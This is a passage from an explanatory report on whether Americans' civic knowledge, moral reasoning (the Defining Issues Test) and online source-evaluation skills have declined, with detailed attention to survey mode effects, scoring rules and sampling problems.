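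The civics test avoids most of this problem because NCES kept the civics and history tests on NAEP's own machines, so the bridge study for school devices has little direct bearing on the civics trend. However, NAEP has been replacing its Surface Pro tablets with Chromebooks. Donoghue and Xu compared the two in 2024 by splitting twelfth-graders within each school between the devices. The Surface Pro group scored 0.4 points higher in maths and 0.5 higher in reading, and either gap could be due to chance. This is reassuring but indirect evidence for civics, since the pupils were older and the subjects were different.

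Staffing could be a bigger worry than hardware. The Trump administration dismissed most of NCES's staff in 2025. Peggy Carr, whom the administration had removed as commissioner that February, doubted that the agency still had the expertise to ensure a well-run test (K-12 Dive, 2025). NCES has since begun hiring again.

NAGB's *Official Summary of Quarterly Governing Board Meeting* (2026) records preliminary indications that participation had raised no substantial concerns. State officials did report opt-outs, mainly in eighth grade, and attributed them partly to worries about mental health and too much testing. If the pupils who opted out would have scored differently from the rest, the average will be slightly off.

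### State results in 2028 and a new framework in 2032

Eighth-graders will take the civics test again in 2028. The questions will still follow the framework that NAGB adopted in 1996, so the national average should be comparable with every earlier one. The test will come two years after the 2026 one, half the usual interval, so it will also help show whether any change in 2026 lasted.

For the first time, states will be able to get their own civics results. NAGB's *National Assessment Governing Board Ushers in Updates to Nation's Report Card Schedule* (2026) says this requires a larger sample but costs the states nothing. Snow and Infante-Green, who run the school systems of Iowa and Rhode Island, urged other states to join in October 2026. Infante-Green also sits on the governing board. The state results can't settle the argument about school closures, because no state has a civics score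 from before the pandemic. States choose whether to take part, so a ranking may leave out those that expect to do badly.

The next round, in 2032, will use a new framework. In September 2026, NAGB named the panels that will help write it, and it aims to finish by August 2027. The first trend for a state that joins in 2028 will therefore span a change in what the test covers.

NAGB's *The National Assessment Governing Board Charge to the Development Panel* (2026) tells the panel to preserve the trend unless content and bridge studies show that this isn't feasible. A bridge study could show how the old and new scales correspond, but it couldn't make the two tests measure the same thing. The charge focuses on content knowledge and allows the test to cover skills only where pupils apply that knowledge. If the new test gives more weight to founding documents and court cases, scores could stay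 the same while pupils got worse at judging an unfamiliar claim.

Other parts of the charge point the opposite way. The board wants questions that use social media posts and news reports and reflect the conditions in which citizens actually learn about issues and make judgments. It also wants more questions that low-scoring pupils can answer. Those would measure more precisely the group in which the 2022 fall was clearest, but the greater precision would make comparison with earlier years harder.

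Twelfth-graders will take the civics test again in 2032, also with optional state results. Patrick Kelly, the board member who presented the charge, warned that it may be impossible to continue their trend, because they last took the test in 2010, on paper. If the trend can't be continued, the United States will have a new series for pupils close to voting age, with no comparable score from before chatbots.

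## What do surveys of adults' political knowledge show over time?

The school tests stop before most pupils can vote, so evidence about adults comes mainly from opinion surveys that include a few factual questions about government. By this measure, American adults knew about as much in 1989 as in the 1940s, although they had spent far longer at school. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania runs the best-known yearly survey. The share of adults who could name all three branches of government rose from 47 per cent in 2022 to 66 per cent in 2023, but the center moved the survey from telephone to web between those two years.

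### A handful of questions

A survey about voting or the news may have room for only about five factual questions. Some are open-ended, as when Annenberg interviewers asked, "Do you happen to know any of the three branches of government?" and then asked people to name them. Others are multiple choice. Pew Research Center's *Quiz*, based on a March 2026 survey of 3,507 adults, asks which of four listed rights the First Amendment to the US Constitution guarantees, and includes a "not sure" option. People may recognise the right answer, freedom of the press, in a list even if they would not have thought of it unprompted. Only 29 per cent named it unprompted in Annenberg's 2026 survey.

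Facts also differ in how long they stay true. *Anachro-Knowledge* (2025), an article on outdated political knowledge, separates static knowledge, such as the features of a constitution, from surveillance knowledge, such as who holds an office. The American political scientists Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter proposed a widely used set of five questions that covers both kinds. The questions cover what office a named politician holds, which party has the most seats in the House of Representatives, which party is more conservative, who decides whether a law is constitutional, and how large a majority Congress needs to override a presidential veto.

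Such short sets of questions measure individuals poorly. Annenberg's researchers combined three of their own knowledge questions into an index with a reliability of about 0.6, so one person's score is typically off by about 0.6 standard deviations. Group averages are far more precise, but they depend on the choice of questions.

### Fifty years of little change

In 1989, Delli Carpini and Keeter repeated questions that pollsters had asked in the 1940s and 1950s. The share of correct answers had stayed about the same or risen slightly on most of them. They present the wider evidence in *What Americans Know about Politics and Why It Matters* (1996).

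That stability is less reassuring given how much schooling increased. About a quarter of American adults over 25 had finished high school in 1940, compared with more than three quarters by 1990. People with more schooling know more about politics, so average knowledge should have risen considerably. When Delli Carpini and Keeter compared people with the same level of education, knowledge had fallen on most questions. Perhaps schools taught less about politics, or perhaps a high school diploma had become less selective, and either would produce the same figures.

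Pew repeated some of the 1989 questions in 2007, after cable news and the internet had arrived. The share who could name the vice-president had fallen from 74 to 69 per cent, and the share who could name their state's governor from 74 to 66. But the share who knew which party controlled the House had risen from 68 to 76 per cent.

The American National Election Studies (ANES), an academic survey of voters that began in 1948, has also asked for decades which party controls the House and what offices various public figures hold. Its trends depend partly on how its staff mark the answers. In 2000 they recorded only about one respondent in ten as knowing who William Rehnquist was, but they had marked many people wrong for calling him a Supreme Court judge rather than Chief Justice. Since 2012 ANES has interviewed people online as well as face to face, so its recent results carry the same risk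 of a mode effect as Annenberg's.

Outside the United States, some of the longer survey series record how informed people feel rather than what they know. In Britain, the Hansard Society asked people each year how much they felt they knew about politics. The share answering "a great deal" or "a fair amount" rose from 42 per cent in 2004 to about half by 2019. This rise could reflect greater confidence rather than greater knowledge.

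### Naming the three branches

Annenberg began its survey in 2006 and ran it by telephone until 2022. The share of adults who could name all three branches of government was 32 per cent in 2018 and 39 per cent in 2019 (Education Week, 2019). It reached 56 per cent in 2021 and fell to 47 per cent in 2022.

Telephone surveys were becoming hard to run. Only about 3 per cent of the people Annenberg tried to reach in 2022 responded, even with payment. The center therefore ran both a telephone and a web version of its survey that August, and has used only the web since 2023.

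| Survey | Mode | Respondents | All three | Two | One | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | phone | 1,113 | 47% | 18% | 11% | 25% |
| August 2022 | web | 1,584 | 72% | 6% | 6% | 15% |
| August 2023 | web | 1,482 | 66% | 10% | 7% | 17% |
| May 2024 | web | 1,590 | 65% | 13% | 8% | 15% |
| August 2025 | web | 1,699 | 70% | 12% | 6% | 13% |
| August 2026 | web | 1,034 | 65% | – | – | – |

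Two samples of the same population, questioned in the same month of 2022, differed by 25 points, with the web result higher than the telephone result. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *2023 Annenberg National Online Panel Constitution Day Survey Topline* (2023) reports both figures alongside the 2023 web result. Comparing the 2022 telephone figure with the 2023 web figure shows a rise of 19 points, while the web figures alone show a fall of 6. The center declined to draw a trend across the switch from telephone to web in *Many Don't Know Key Facts About U.S. Constitution, Annenberg Civics Study Finds* (2023).

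Some web respondents looked up the answer. In an experiment described in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Mode Effects in Online Knowledge Surveys* (2023), asking respondents to promise not to look up answers lowered the share who named all three branches from 72 to 63 per cent. The center added the same pledge to its main survey in 2023, which may account for that year's 6-point fall to 66 per cent. That is still far above 47 per cent, so looking up answers probably explains only part of the gap. Web respondents can also reread a question and take their time. They used the internet more often than the telephone sample did and were more partisan, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for both.

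The size of the gap depended on the question. In each mode, 46 per cent correctly said who has the final say when the president and the Supreme Court disagree about whether an action is constitutional. That question offered everyone "not sure" as an answer. Another question, about what happens when the Supreme Court decides a case by 5 votes to 4, did not offer "don't know". Over the phone, 55 per cent answered correctly and 13 per cent volunteered "don't know". On the web, 74 per cent answered correctly and almost nobody skipped the question. If the 13 per cent had guessed at random among the three answers, the telephone figure would have risen by only about 4 points, so forced guessing cannot explain most of that 19-point gap either.

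Page layout also affected the answers. Web respondents saw five empty boxes for First Amendment rights, while telephone interviewers didn't say how many to name. On the web, 15 per cent listed the right to bear arms, which is in the Second Amendment, compared with 9 per cent by phone. The researchers suspect that web respondents were trying to fill all the boxes.

### Up 5 points, then down 5

The web results since 2023 are easier to compare with each other. *Americans' Knowledge of Civics Increases, Annenberg Survey Finds* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2025) reports a statistically significant rise from 65 to 70 per cent. A year later the figure was back at 65 per cent, a result the center called "statistically unchanged" (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026).

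*A Third of Americans Cannot Name the Three Branches of Government* (Rozansky, 2026) reports that 35 per cent of adults could not name all three branches in 2026, while 65 per cent could. The 35 per cent includes people who named two. In 2025, about 30 per cent could not name all three, and only 13 per cent could name none.

The two changes received different labels mainly because the samples differed in size. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2024) reported a margin of error of 3.3 points for 1,590 respondents. The center's *Constitution Day Survey 2025* (2025) reported 3.5 points for 1,699 respondents, although the press release counts 1,684. The 2025 margin is wider despite the bigger sample because the answers needed heavier weighting to match the population. After weighting, the 2025 answers carried about as much information as 800 answers from a simple random sample.

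Given those margins, a change between 2024 and 2025 had to reach about 4.5 points to be significant, so the 5-point change was just large enough. The 2026 survey had only 1,034 respondents. If weighting reduced its precision about as much as it did for the 2022 and 2023 web surveys, a change from 2025 had to reach about 5.1 points, so the 5-point fall was not quite significant. The true change between 2025 and 2026 could have been anything from roughly zero to a fall of 10 points.

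The rise in 2025 may also have come from a change of respondents. The center has several standing panels, groups of people who agree to answer surveys repeatedly. In 2022, 72 per cent of the panel that later took the 2025 survey named all three branches, compared with 66 per cent of another web sample a month later. According to the center's notes, the 2025 panel had last answered these questions in 2022, which implies that the 2024 respondents were not from that panel. The notes are not entirely reliable, because the 2023 documents show the same panel answering the questions that year too. Switching panels could by itself produce a 5-point difference.

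### When the news teaches the answer

Annenberg's researchers attribute many of the rises and falls to the news. They link the gains of 2020 and 2021 to two impeachments, a presidential election and the attack on the Capitol, and the 2025 gain to the many executive orders and court cases at the start of Donald Trump's second term. This explanation is plausible, but the center proposed it after seeing the results, and important political events happen nearly every year. In 2023 the center listed four criminal indictments of Trump and several major Supreme Court rulings, yet the web figure was lower than in 2022.

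Some changes in survey results are too large and fast to reflect changes in what people know. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans' Civics Knowledge Drops on First Amendment and Branches of Government* (2022) reports that 56 per cent of respondents named freedom of religion as a First Amendment right in 2021, and 24 per cent in 2022. Both surveys were conducted by telephone. A third of the country is unlikely to have forgotten this right in a year. More probably, it came to mind less easily, or the interviewers pressed less hard for further answers.

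Different questions can give opposite trends, so relying on one can mislead researchers about whether civic knowledge is improving. In surveys conducted entirely by telephone between 2019 and 2022, the share of adults who could name the three branches of government rose by 8 points, while the share who knew that the Supreme Court has the final say on a president's actions fell by 15 points, from 61 to 46 per cent.

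### The same question can get harder or easier

The correct answer to a survey question about who holds an office changes when a new person takes over, even if the wording stays the same. Suppose a voter learned her governor's name four years ago and has not followed the news since. If that governor is still in office, she scores a point. If a successor took over last month, she gets the same mark as someone who never knew any governor's name. A survey taken soon after an election with many new winners would therefore show a fall in knowledge, even if people were paying as much attention as before. Recording people's wrong answers would help, because naming the previous governor is a different kind of mistake from naming someone at random.

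Institutional facts can also go out of date. The European Commission's Eurobarometer surveys have included a question on how many countries belong to the European Union. The correct answer was 27 in 2007, rose to 28 in 2013 and returned to 27 in 2020, so a citizen who kept giving the 2007 answer would have been wrong from 2013 to 2020.

The Washington Times (2024) reported that 55 per cent of Annenberg's respondents in 2024 knew that Democrats controlled the Senate, and 56 per cent knew that Republicans controlled the House. By September 2025 Republicans held both chambers and the presidency, so someone who knew only the president's party could guess both answers. Pew Research Center asked adults about the two chambers that month and divided them into four groups by their political activity, community involvement, religious attendance and attention to news. Pew's *Less engaged groups are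 more likely to answer 'not sure'* reports that even in the least engaged group, 59 per cent knew who controlled the Senate and 58 per cent knew who controlled the House. The two organisations used different samples, so the results cannot show how much easier the question had become, but comparing them directly would probably overstate any gain in knowledge.

Pew's figures also show how much a "not sure" option matters. On Senate control, 84 per cent of the most politically active group answered correctly, 25 points more than the least engaged group. But only 4 per cent of the least engaged group answered wrongly, while 37 per cent said they were not sure. If everyone who was unsure had guessed between the two parties and half had guessed correctly, the gap would have shrunk from 25 points to 11. Adding or removing the option between survey rounds, or a change in people's willingness to admit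 that they don't know, could therefore create an apparent trend in knowledge.

### Does it matter what people can recall?

The political scientist Arthur Lupia argues in *Uninformed* (2016) that these quizzes are a poor measure of whether people can choose well. He asks which facts a person needs for a given decision, and finds that people who write knowledge questions seldom show that their questions test those facts. The voter in the tram referendum needs to know who repays the loan, but she could vote sensibly without being able to name the chief justice.

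Lupia had studied a case of this kind in California, where voters in 1988 faced five competing proposals on insurance reform. He surveyed 339 voters about the proposals and which ones the insurance industry supported. Those who knew little about the details but knew the industry's position voted much like those who knew the details, while those who knew neither voted differently. Voters could therefore use the industry's position in place of some detailed knowledge, but only if they knew what that position was.

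Delli Carpini and Keeter reply that factual knowledge goes together with better judgment in general. In their data, better-informed people held more consistent views across related issues, changed their answers less when interviewed again, and voted more in line with their stated opinions. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who directed the Annenberg survey, defends asking which party controls Congress on the grounds that people who don't know may blame or reward the wrong one.

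In *Uninformed Votes* (1996), Larry Bartels, another political scientist, tried to measure how ignorance affects people's votes. He compared voters in six presidential elections from 1972 to 1992 with others of similar age, income, race and other characteristics whom interviewers had rated as very well informed. On average, a voter's probability of choosing a given candidate differed by about 10 percentage points from what it would have been with full information. Many of these differences cancelled out across the electorate, but sitting presidents still did about 5 points better than they would have with fully informed voters.

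These results suggest that factual recall is relevant to political judgment, but they don't show that learning more facts would improve anyone's judgment. People who know more facts also tend to be more interested in politics, and that interest may explain why their votes match their opinions. Stable opinions are also ambiguous evidence of deliberative capacity, which includes being able to change one's mind for a good reason. They may come from careful thought or from loyalty to a party.

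Respondents' effort also affects their scores. Markus Prior and Arthur Lupia gave some members of a national sample a small payment for each correct answer, others extra time, and others both. These changes raised the number of correct answers by 11 to 24 per cent. Falling survey scores could therefore reflect less effort rather than a loss of knowledge.

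## Have scores on moral reasoning tests fallen?

A voter who knows who repays the tram loan must still judge whether the plan is fair to those people. Moral reasoning tests come closer to measuring that judgment, because they present dilemmas and record which considerations a person treats as important. Two American studies, one of millennials and one of journalists, reported lower scores than earlier groups. Neither study followed a representative sample over time, and differences between the groups or the tests could explain much of the gap.

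### From interviews to a questionnaire

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg studied moral development by asking people to solve dilemmas and explain their answers. In the most famous dilemma, Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that his dying wife needs. Kohlberg cared more about people's reasons than about whether they chose theft. He sorted the reasons into three levels, which *Validity study using factor analyses on the Defining Issues Test-2* describes. At the preconventional level, people think about punishment and personal benefit. At the conventional level, they try to keep good relationships and uphold social norms. At the postconventional level, they judge laws and norms by universal principles. Each level has two stages.

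Interviews took a lot of work to score, and few people in any country reached the top two stages. James Rest of the University of Minnesota published a quicker alternative in 1974, the Defining Issues Test (DIT), in which people judge ready-made considerations. Rest, Thoma and colleagues (1997) recall in *Alchemy and Beyond* that Kohlberg compared the project to alchemy because getting moral development scores out of a multiple-choice test seemed too good to be true. The DIT was later the most common measure in the studies covered by *To kill or not to kill*, a review of moral decision-making tests.

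Rest's group came to see the format as an advantage. Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999) argue in *DIT2* that people cannot reliably explain how they reach a moral judgment, much as a three-year-old follows rules of grammar that she cannot state. Recognising a good line of reasoning is also easier than producing one, which may be why postconventional thinking appears more often on the DIT than it did in interviews.

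This is also a weakness for a study of delegation. A voter who has relied on an AI system for years might still pick out a strong reason from a list but find it harder to think of one herself, and the DIT would not detect that loss. Test-takers also don't have to answer another person's objection, so the DIT covers only a small part of deliberative capacity.

### Twelve considerations and four ranks

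The original test has six dilemmas, and the 1999 revision, DIT-2, has five. The Center for the Study of Ethical Development's *About the DIT* summarises the dilemmas. In one DIT-2 dilemma, a father thinks about stealing food for his starving family from a rich man who is hoarding it. In another, the chair of a school board must decide whether to hold a public meeting that could turn dangerous. After each story, people rate the importance of 12 considerations and rank the top four.

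Rest's group replaced Kohlberg's six stages with three *schemas*, general patterns of thought that people use to interpret a situation. *Regression of Moral Reasoning during Medical Education* cites an analysis of more than 44,000 people whose answers clustered this way. In the tram referendum, a voter using the *personal interest* schema might ask whether the line will stop near her house. With the *maintaining norms* schema, she might ask whether the council followed the law when it called the vote. With the *postconventional* schema, she might ask whether it is fair to bind future residents to a loan they had no say in.

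Each consideration in the test is a fragment of an argument, so people have to fill in the rest with their own thinking. A few sound lofty but mean nothing, and are included to catch people who pick whatever seems impressive.

The P score measures how highly a person ranks the postconventional items. Each one scores 4 points if ranked first, 3 if second, 2 if third and 1 if fourth. A respondent who ranks postconventional items first and third in all six dilemmas gets 4 + 2 = 6 points per dilemma, or 36 in total. The four ranks are worth 10 points per dilemma, or 60 in total, so her P score is 36 / 60 × 100 = 60. The highest possible score is 95, because some dilemmas offer fewer than four postconventional items.

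The P score ignores the ratings and the lower-stage items. In 1997 Rest's group introduced the N2 score, which adds a measure of how clearly a person separates the two kinds of item:

separation = (average rating of postconventional items − average rating of personal interest items) / SD of her ratings of both kinds

Scorers multiply this by three and add it to the P score. They then rescale the result so that N2 has the same average and spread as the P score had in a 1995 sample of 1,115 people. Two people who rank the same items at the top have equal P scores, but if only one of them dismisses the personal interest items, that person has the higher N2.

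Scores rise with practice. Rest and colleagues cite a review of more than 50 moral education studies, in which dilemma discussion programmes raised scores by 0.41 SD, compared with a rise of 0.09 SD in the comparison groups. The delegation hypothesis would predict that these gains fade when practice ends, but the studies did not test this.

### Two reports of decline

*Exploring and Comparing Cognitive Moral Reasoning of Millennials and Across Multiple Generations* (Weber and Elm, 2018) compares its results for millennials with published results for earlier generations of college students. The figures below, from Duquesne University's *Millennials Demonstrate Poorer Moral Reasoning Than Past Generations*, give the share of the time each group used principled reasoning, which corresponds to Kohlberg's highest level.

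| Group | Principled reasoning |
|---|---|
| Baby boomers, in college in the 1960s and 1970s | 42% |
| Generation X, in college in the 1980s and 1990s | 37% |
| Millennials in other studies | 31% |
| Millennials in Weber and Elm's study | under 25% |

The two groups of millennials differ by more than 6 points, a gap at least as large as the one between Generation X and the first group. The choice of students or of test can therefore matter as much as the generation. Weber and Elm studied business students, who scored lower than other students. They also used a new test, with dilemmas set in business, that the earlier generations had never taken.

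Women in the study used principled reasoning more often when the dilemma involved a woman (29 per cent of the time) than when it involved a man (20 per cent). That 9-point difference is larger than the one between baby boomers and Generation X.

The fall from 42 to 37 to 31 per cent is harder to dismiss, because it does not depend on Weber and Elm's own sample. It is consistent with a real decline, but also with colleges having started to admit a wider range of students.

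Patrick Ferrucci and two colleagues gave the DIT to 171 U.S. journalists in an experiment to test whether reminding them of their profession would raise their scores, and it did not. The researchers then found that the group had scored lower than journalists in another study 13 years earlier, as Dolan (2019) reports in *New study finds journalists score far lower in moral reasoning*. Ferrucci attributed the lower scores to the industry now doing less to pass on its professional ethics.

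Two random samples of about 170 people each would typically differ by only 0.1 SD, so chance is unlikely to explain a large drop. A bigger concern is that everyone in the later study identified as a digital journalist, and such people may differ in age or training from the journalists studied 13 years earlier. Ferrucci also raised the possibility that scores were falling throughout society, in which case the drop would have nothing to do with journalism. Testing this would have required comparable groups of non-journalists in both years.

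Some researchers have reported that moral reasoning "regresses" in medical school. In *Exploring moral competence regression*, first-year medical students averaged 29.4 and fifth-years 21.9 on a score devised by the German researcher Georg Lind, a difference of about half a standard deviation. If the difference reflects their training, more education does not always bring higher scores. But the study compares students at two points in a degree, so it doesn't show whether today's students reason worse than those of 20 years ago.

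### Who took the test, and which version

The largest set of recent results covers 73,740 people, with an average age of 23, who took the DIT-2 between 2011 and 2020. In *Moral reasoning development*, Gungordu, Nabizadehchianeh and colleagues (2024) used these results to publish new norms, which are typical scores that researchers can compare a class or profession with. Scores generally rose with education, though not consistently, and women had higher postconventional and N2 scores than men at every level of education.

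The Center for the Study of Ethical Development, which maintains the data at the University of Alabama, describes these norms as the first update in 14 years. The difference between the old and new averages may not reflect a real trend, because the database contains whichever people researchers chose to test, and their mix can change. With 73,740 people, random error in the average would be only about 0.004 SD, but even a sample that large can be unrepresentative.

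As with the American civics test, the average score can change just because the mix of test-takers changes. In a dozen studies covering 755 American students, final-year students scored 0.8 SD higher than first-years. In a sample of only these two groups, raising the share of first-years from half to three quarters would lower the average by 0.2 SD.

Comparing people at the same level of education would remove that problem, but the mix of people at each level also changes over time. About half of American school-leavers went straight to college in the mid-1970s, compared with about two thirds in the late 2010s, so first-year students came from a narrower group in 1975 than in 2015. As more of the stronger pupils who would once have skipped college enrolled, average scores could fall both among students and among people who never went to college, even if the population's average stayed the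 same or rose. Comparisons of political knowledge among people with equal schooling had the same problem.

The published norms group people by education, gender and age but not by year, so they cannot show a trend within the decade. They end two years before ChatGPT appeared, so they could serve as a baseline if researchers later give similar groups the same version of the test.

Keeping a test unchanged can also make its scores harder to compare over time. Rest's group left the original DIT unchanged for 25 years so that studies would remain comparable. One of its dilemmas asks whether students should take over a university building to protest against the Vietnam War. This was a recent controversy for students in 1974 but history for students in 1995, so the dilemma may not have tested the same thing in both groups.

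DIT-2 replaced that dilemma with one about a demonstration against American foreign policy and changed the rules for excluding careless respondents. The old rules typically removed more than 10 per cent of a sample, and the new ones remove fewer people. If careless respondents tend to score low, keeping more of them would lower the average.

In *Measuring Moral Reasoning using Moral Dilemmas*, Choi, Han and colleagues gave 353 students a short new version of the test, along with three stories from the original. The two P scores had a correlation of 0.71, or 0.87 after correcting for measurement error. Even if the versions rank people in much the same order, one may give lower scores on average, so the scores would still need to be put on a common scale before being used to measure a trend.

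The 245 students who took the short version online scored about the same as the 108 who took it in a laboratory. This is weak evidence that taking the test online doesn't change scores much. The online group was younger and had a higher share of women, and the study took place before people at home could ask a chatbot for help.

### Reasoning or politics?

If a high score partly reflects political outlook, a shift in opinion could look like a change in reasoning. Nicholas Emler and colleagues raised this objection in 1983. They had people take the DIT once as themselves and once as they thought a political radical or a conservative would answer. Moderates and right-wingers scored higher when they answered as radicals. People who lacked the capacity for postconventional reasoning should not have been able to do that, so Emler's group concluded that the test largely measures political identity.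 In *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach* (1999), Rest, Narvaez and colleagues summarise the charge as political ideology "masquerading as cognitive development".

The way Rest built the scale gives the objection some support. He found early on that professionals in political science and philosophy scored highest, and he used them to set the scale's upper end. These experts also tended to agree on what the characters in the dilemmas should do. The center now counts how often a respondent makes the same choices as the experts and treats the total as a measure of humanitarian liberalism.

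Rest's group accepts that DIT scores are linked to political attitudes. The correlation is typically 0.40 to 0.60, which means that the two share between 16 and 36 per cent of their variation. The group expects this because the test concerns what it calls *macromorality*, the fairness of laws and institutions, which is much of what people argue about in politics. Scores also correlate at about 0.6 with how well people understand moral arguments. They help predict outcomes such as gains from moral education even after researchers allow for political attitudes and verbal ability, which a questionnaire that measured only liberalism should not do.

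The reply gives good reason to think the DIT measures more than politics, but comparing scores across years also requires the political part of the score to stay constant. Suppose scores have a 0.5 correlation with liberal attitudes, and that it comes entirely from politics. Students who became 0.4 SD more liberal would then score about 0.2 SD higher without reasoning any better, which could hide a real decline. A shift to the right would lower scores even if students reasoned just as well. Researchers could check for this by asking about political views in every round and comparing people with similar views across years.

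### The belief that morals are declining

Reports of falling scores match most people's belief that morality is declining. *The illusion of moral decline* (Mastroianni and Gilbert, 2023) covers 177 survey questions about whether morality had changed, put to 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84 per cent of the questions, most people said it had got worse. The proportion who said so was about the same in recent surveys as 70 years earlier. Surveys in 59 other countries gave similar results.

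To test whether people were right that morality had been falling for decades, Mastroianni and Gilbert used survey questions about the present, such as whether others had treated the respondent with respect the day before. They found 107 questions that pollsters had repeated at least ten years apart, with answers from about 4.5 million people between 1965 and 2020. If morality had fallen, those answers should have become more negative over time, but they did not.

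Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that people hear more about bad behaviour than good, and that the emotional impact of bad memories fades faster than that of good ones. Together, these effects would make the present look worse than the past in any era. Consistent with this, the perceived decline weakened, disappeared or reversed when respondents judged people they knew well or times before they were born.

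People's answers could stay the same even if conduct changed, because their standards could change too. Someone who expects less courtesy than her grandmother did may feel just as respected when she is treated less courteously. Laboratory games help here because they record behaviour. Mingliang Yuan and colleagues gathered decades of games in which players can cooperate or act selfishly, and found that cooperation rose by about 10 percentage points between 1956 and 2017.

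Both kinds of evidence concern how individuals treat each other, which is closer to what Rest's group calls *micromorality*. A voter may be as kind to her neighbours as her grandparents were to theirs and still be worse than they were at judging whether a public loan is fair. Stable conduct is therefore a good reason to doubt a general moral collapse, but it doesn't show whether people have become worse at reasoning about public questions.

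## How well can people evaluate online information, and is it tracked?

A voter who looks online for facts about a tram loan may find sites that belong to groups with money at stake. Researchers at Stanford University call the skill of judging such sources *civic online reasoning*. Nearly all the American high school students they tested in 2018 and 2019 did badly. Lessons can raise scores quickly. The Stanford surveys don't track the skill over time. The closest substitute is an international study of digital skills, in which scores typically fell between 2013 and 2023, but it measures much more than how well people evaluate sources.

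### Who is behind the website?

In one Stanford task, students imagine they are researching global warming and find the website of an organisation called Friends of Science. They have to decide whether it is a credible source and explain why, and they can search the live internet as they work. *Measuring what matters* explains that the site has several features students wrongly take as signs of credibility, including a .org address, references to scientific studies and staff with advanced degrees. Friends of Science argues that humans are not responsible for climate change, and the fossil fuel industry helps fund it. The quickest way to learn this is to leave the site and search for the organisation's name.

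Markers score the explanation as well as the verdict. The Stanford group's rubrics have three levels:

- **Mastery:** the student rejects the site, says who is behind it and explains why that matters.
- **Emerging:** the student is on the right track but gives an incomplete explanation.
- **Beginning:** the student trusts the site, or rejects it for a reason that has little to do with credibility.

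A student who distrusts the site because it looks cheap therefore gets no credit, even though her verdict is right.

In *Students' Civic Online Reasoning*, Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2021) gave six written tasks to 3,446 students whose backgrounds matched those of American high school students as a whole. One task used a climate website, and 96 per cent of students never learned of its ties to the fossil fuel industry. Two thirds could not tell news stories from advertisements on *Slate* magazine's homepage. Another task showed an anonymous Facebook video, filmed in Russia, that claimed to reveal ballot stuffing in the United States. Over half the students thought it was strong evidence of fraud. According to the Stanford History Education Group's *Students' Civic Online Reasoning*, only three students in more than 3,000 found the source of the video, and 90 per cent of students got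 no credit on four of the six tasks.

These scores are so low that the test would be poor at detecting a decline in skill. If 96 of 100 students already get no credit on a task, their scores cannot fall however much skill they lose, and the success rate can drop by only 4 percentage points. The same task leaves plenty of room to detect improvement.

The results also mix ability with habit. A student may know how to search for an organisation but not think of doing so.

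### Reading laterally

*Lateral reading* means leaving an unfamiliar page to see what other sources say about it. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew identified the strategy by watching professional fact checkers, historians and Stanford students evaluate websites. The fact checkers soon opened new tabs and looked up the organisation behind the site. The historians and students more often stayed on the page and judged it by its appearance or content, and often reached the wrong conclusion.

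*Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021) tested whether ordinary schools could teach students to evaluate online information. Teachers in one city gave six one-hour lessons over three months, as part of a compulsory government course. The researchers compared 271 students in those classes with 228 who followed the usual course, and the students who had the lessons became significantly better at judging online content. The abstract describes a matched design, with similar comparison classes, while the Stanford Graduate School of Education calls the study a randomised experiment. If the researchers matched the classes without assigning them at random, keener teachers could explain part of the gain.

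*Measuring what matters* reports that the share of students who tried to read laterally rose from 7 to 61 per cent after five lessons in a ninth-grade biology course. If the tendency to read laterally follows a bell curve, this is a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations, more than ten times the fall in international civics scores between 2016 and 2022. But all 109 students had the same teacher, who had helped design the lessons, and there was no comparison group. The test also closely resembled what the students had practised.

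Such a quick gain suggests that many students could follow a simple routine but had lacked one. Some students who left the page still reached a poor judgment, because they found that Exxon Mobil had funded the site and took this as a sign of credibility.

The same students answered a multiple-choice question about whether a well-referenced Wikipedia article or a weak page on a university's website was the better place to start research. Before the lessons, only 6 per cent chose the right reasoning, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random guessing among the four options. Many students believed that Wikipedia was never useful or that university addresses were always reliable. After the lessons, 59 per cent answered correctly. National scores on this question could therefore change with what schools tell students about Wikipedia, even if students' skill at investigating an unfamiliar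 source stayed the same.

If delegation erodes this skill, researchers will need to know how long the skill lasts without practice. *Instruction Increases Canadian Students' Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2023) partly addresses this question. The study compared 316 students who had taken a course in lateral reading with 287 who had not, and later retested 994 students from the wider group that took the course.

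### Why suspicion can look like skill

Open-ended tasks are slow to mark, so many researchers ask people to rate headlines instead. The Misinformation Susceptibility Test, developed by Rakoen Maertens and colleagues, has ten real and ten fake headlines, and people judge each one from the headline alone. YouGov gave the test to about 1,500 American adults in 2023, and they classified roughly 65 per cent of the headlines correctly.

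A test that asks people to rate made-up posts cannot show whether they would investigate a source. *Measuring what matters* describes a study in which participants rated a made-up tweet claiming that left-wing extremism was damaging the world economy. The researchers wanted people to distrust its polarising language. But *Foreign Policy*, a respected magazine, has published a similar headline about far-right extremism, and a reader who looked up the magazine would have had good reason to take the headline seriously.

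Scoring also has to separate accuracy from general suspicion. A person who calls everything false catches every fake and rejects every true report. One common measure of *discernment*, the ability to tell true from false, is

discernment = share of true headlines called true − share of false headlines called true

| Person | Fakes caught (of 10) | True headlines accepted (of 10) | Total correct | Discernment |
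|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls everything false | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Calls everything true | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Voter before a course | 6 | 8 | 14 | 0.4 |
| Same voter, only more suspicious | 8 | 6 | 14 | 0.4 |
| Same voter, better at telling them apart | 8 | 8 | 16 | 0.6 |

The last two voters would show the same improvement on a test with only fake headlines, although only one of them had learned anything useful. Total scores avoid this problem when a test has equal numbers of true and false headlines. But if 15 of the 20 headlines were fake, someone who called them all false would get 15 right.

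This problem has affected studies of games that teach people to spot misinformation. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed experiments on these games and found that players had become more likely to call headlines false, but no better at telling true from false. People may already be more likely to doubt true news than to believe false news. Jan Pfänder and Sacha Altay pooled studies covering more than 190,000 people in 40 countries and found that people were generally good at telling true news from false, but better at recognising false news as false than true news as true.

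Warnings about AI-generated fakes could make people more suspicious of everything. Surveys that counted only the fakes people caught would then show rising skill, even as people rejected accurate reporting more often.

### A live-web test is hard to repeat

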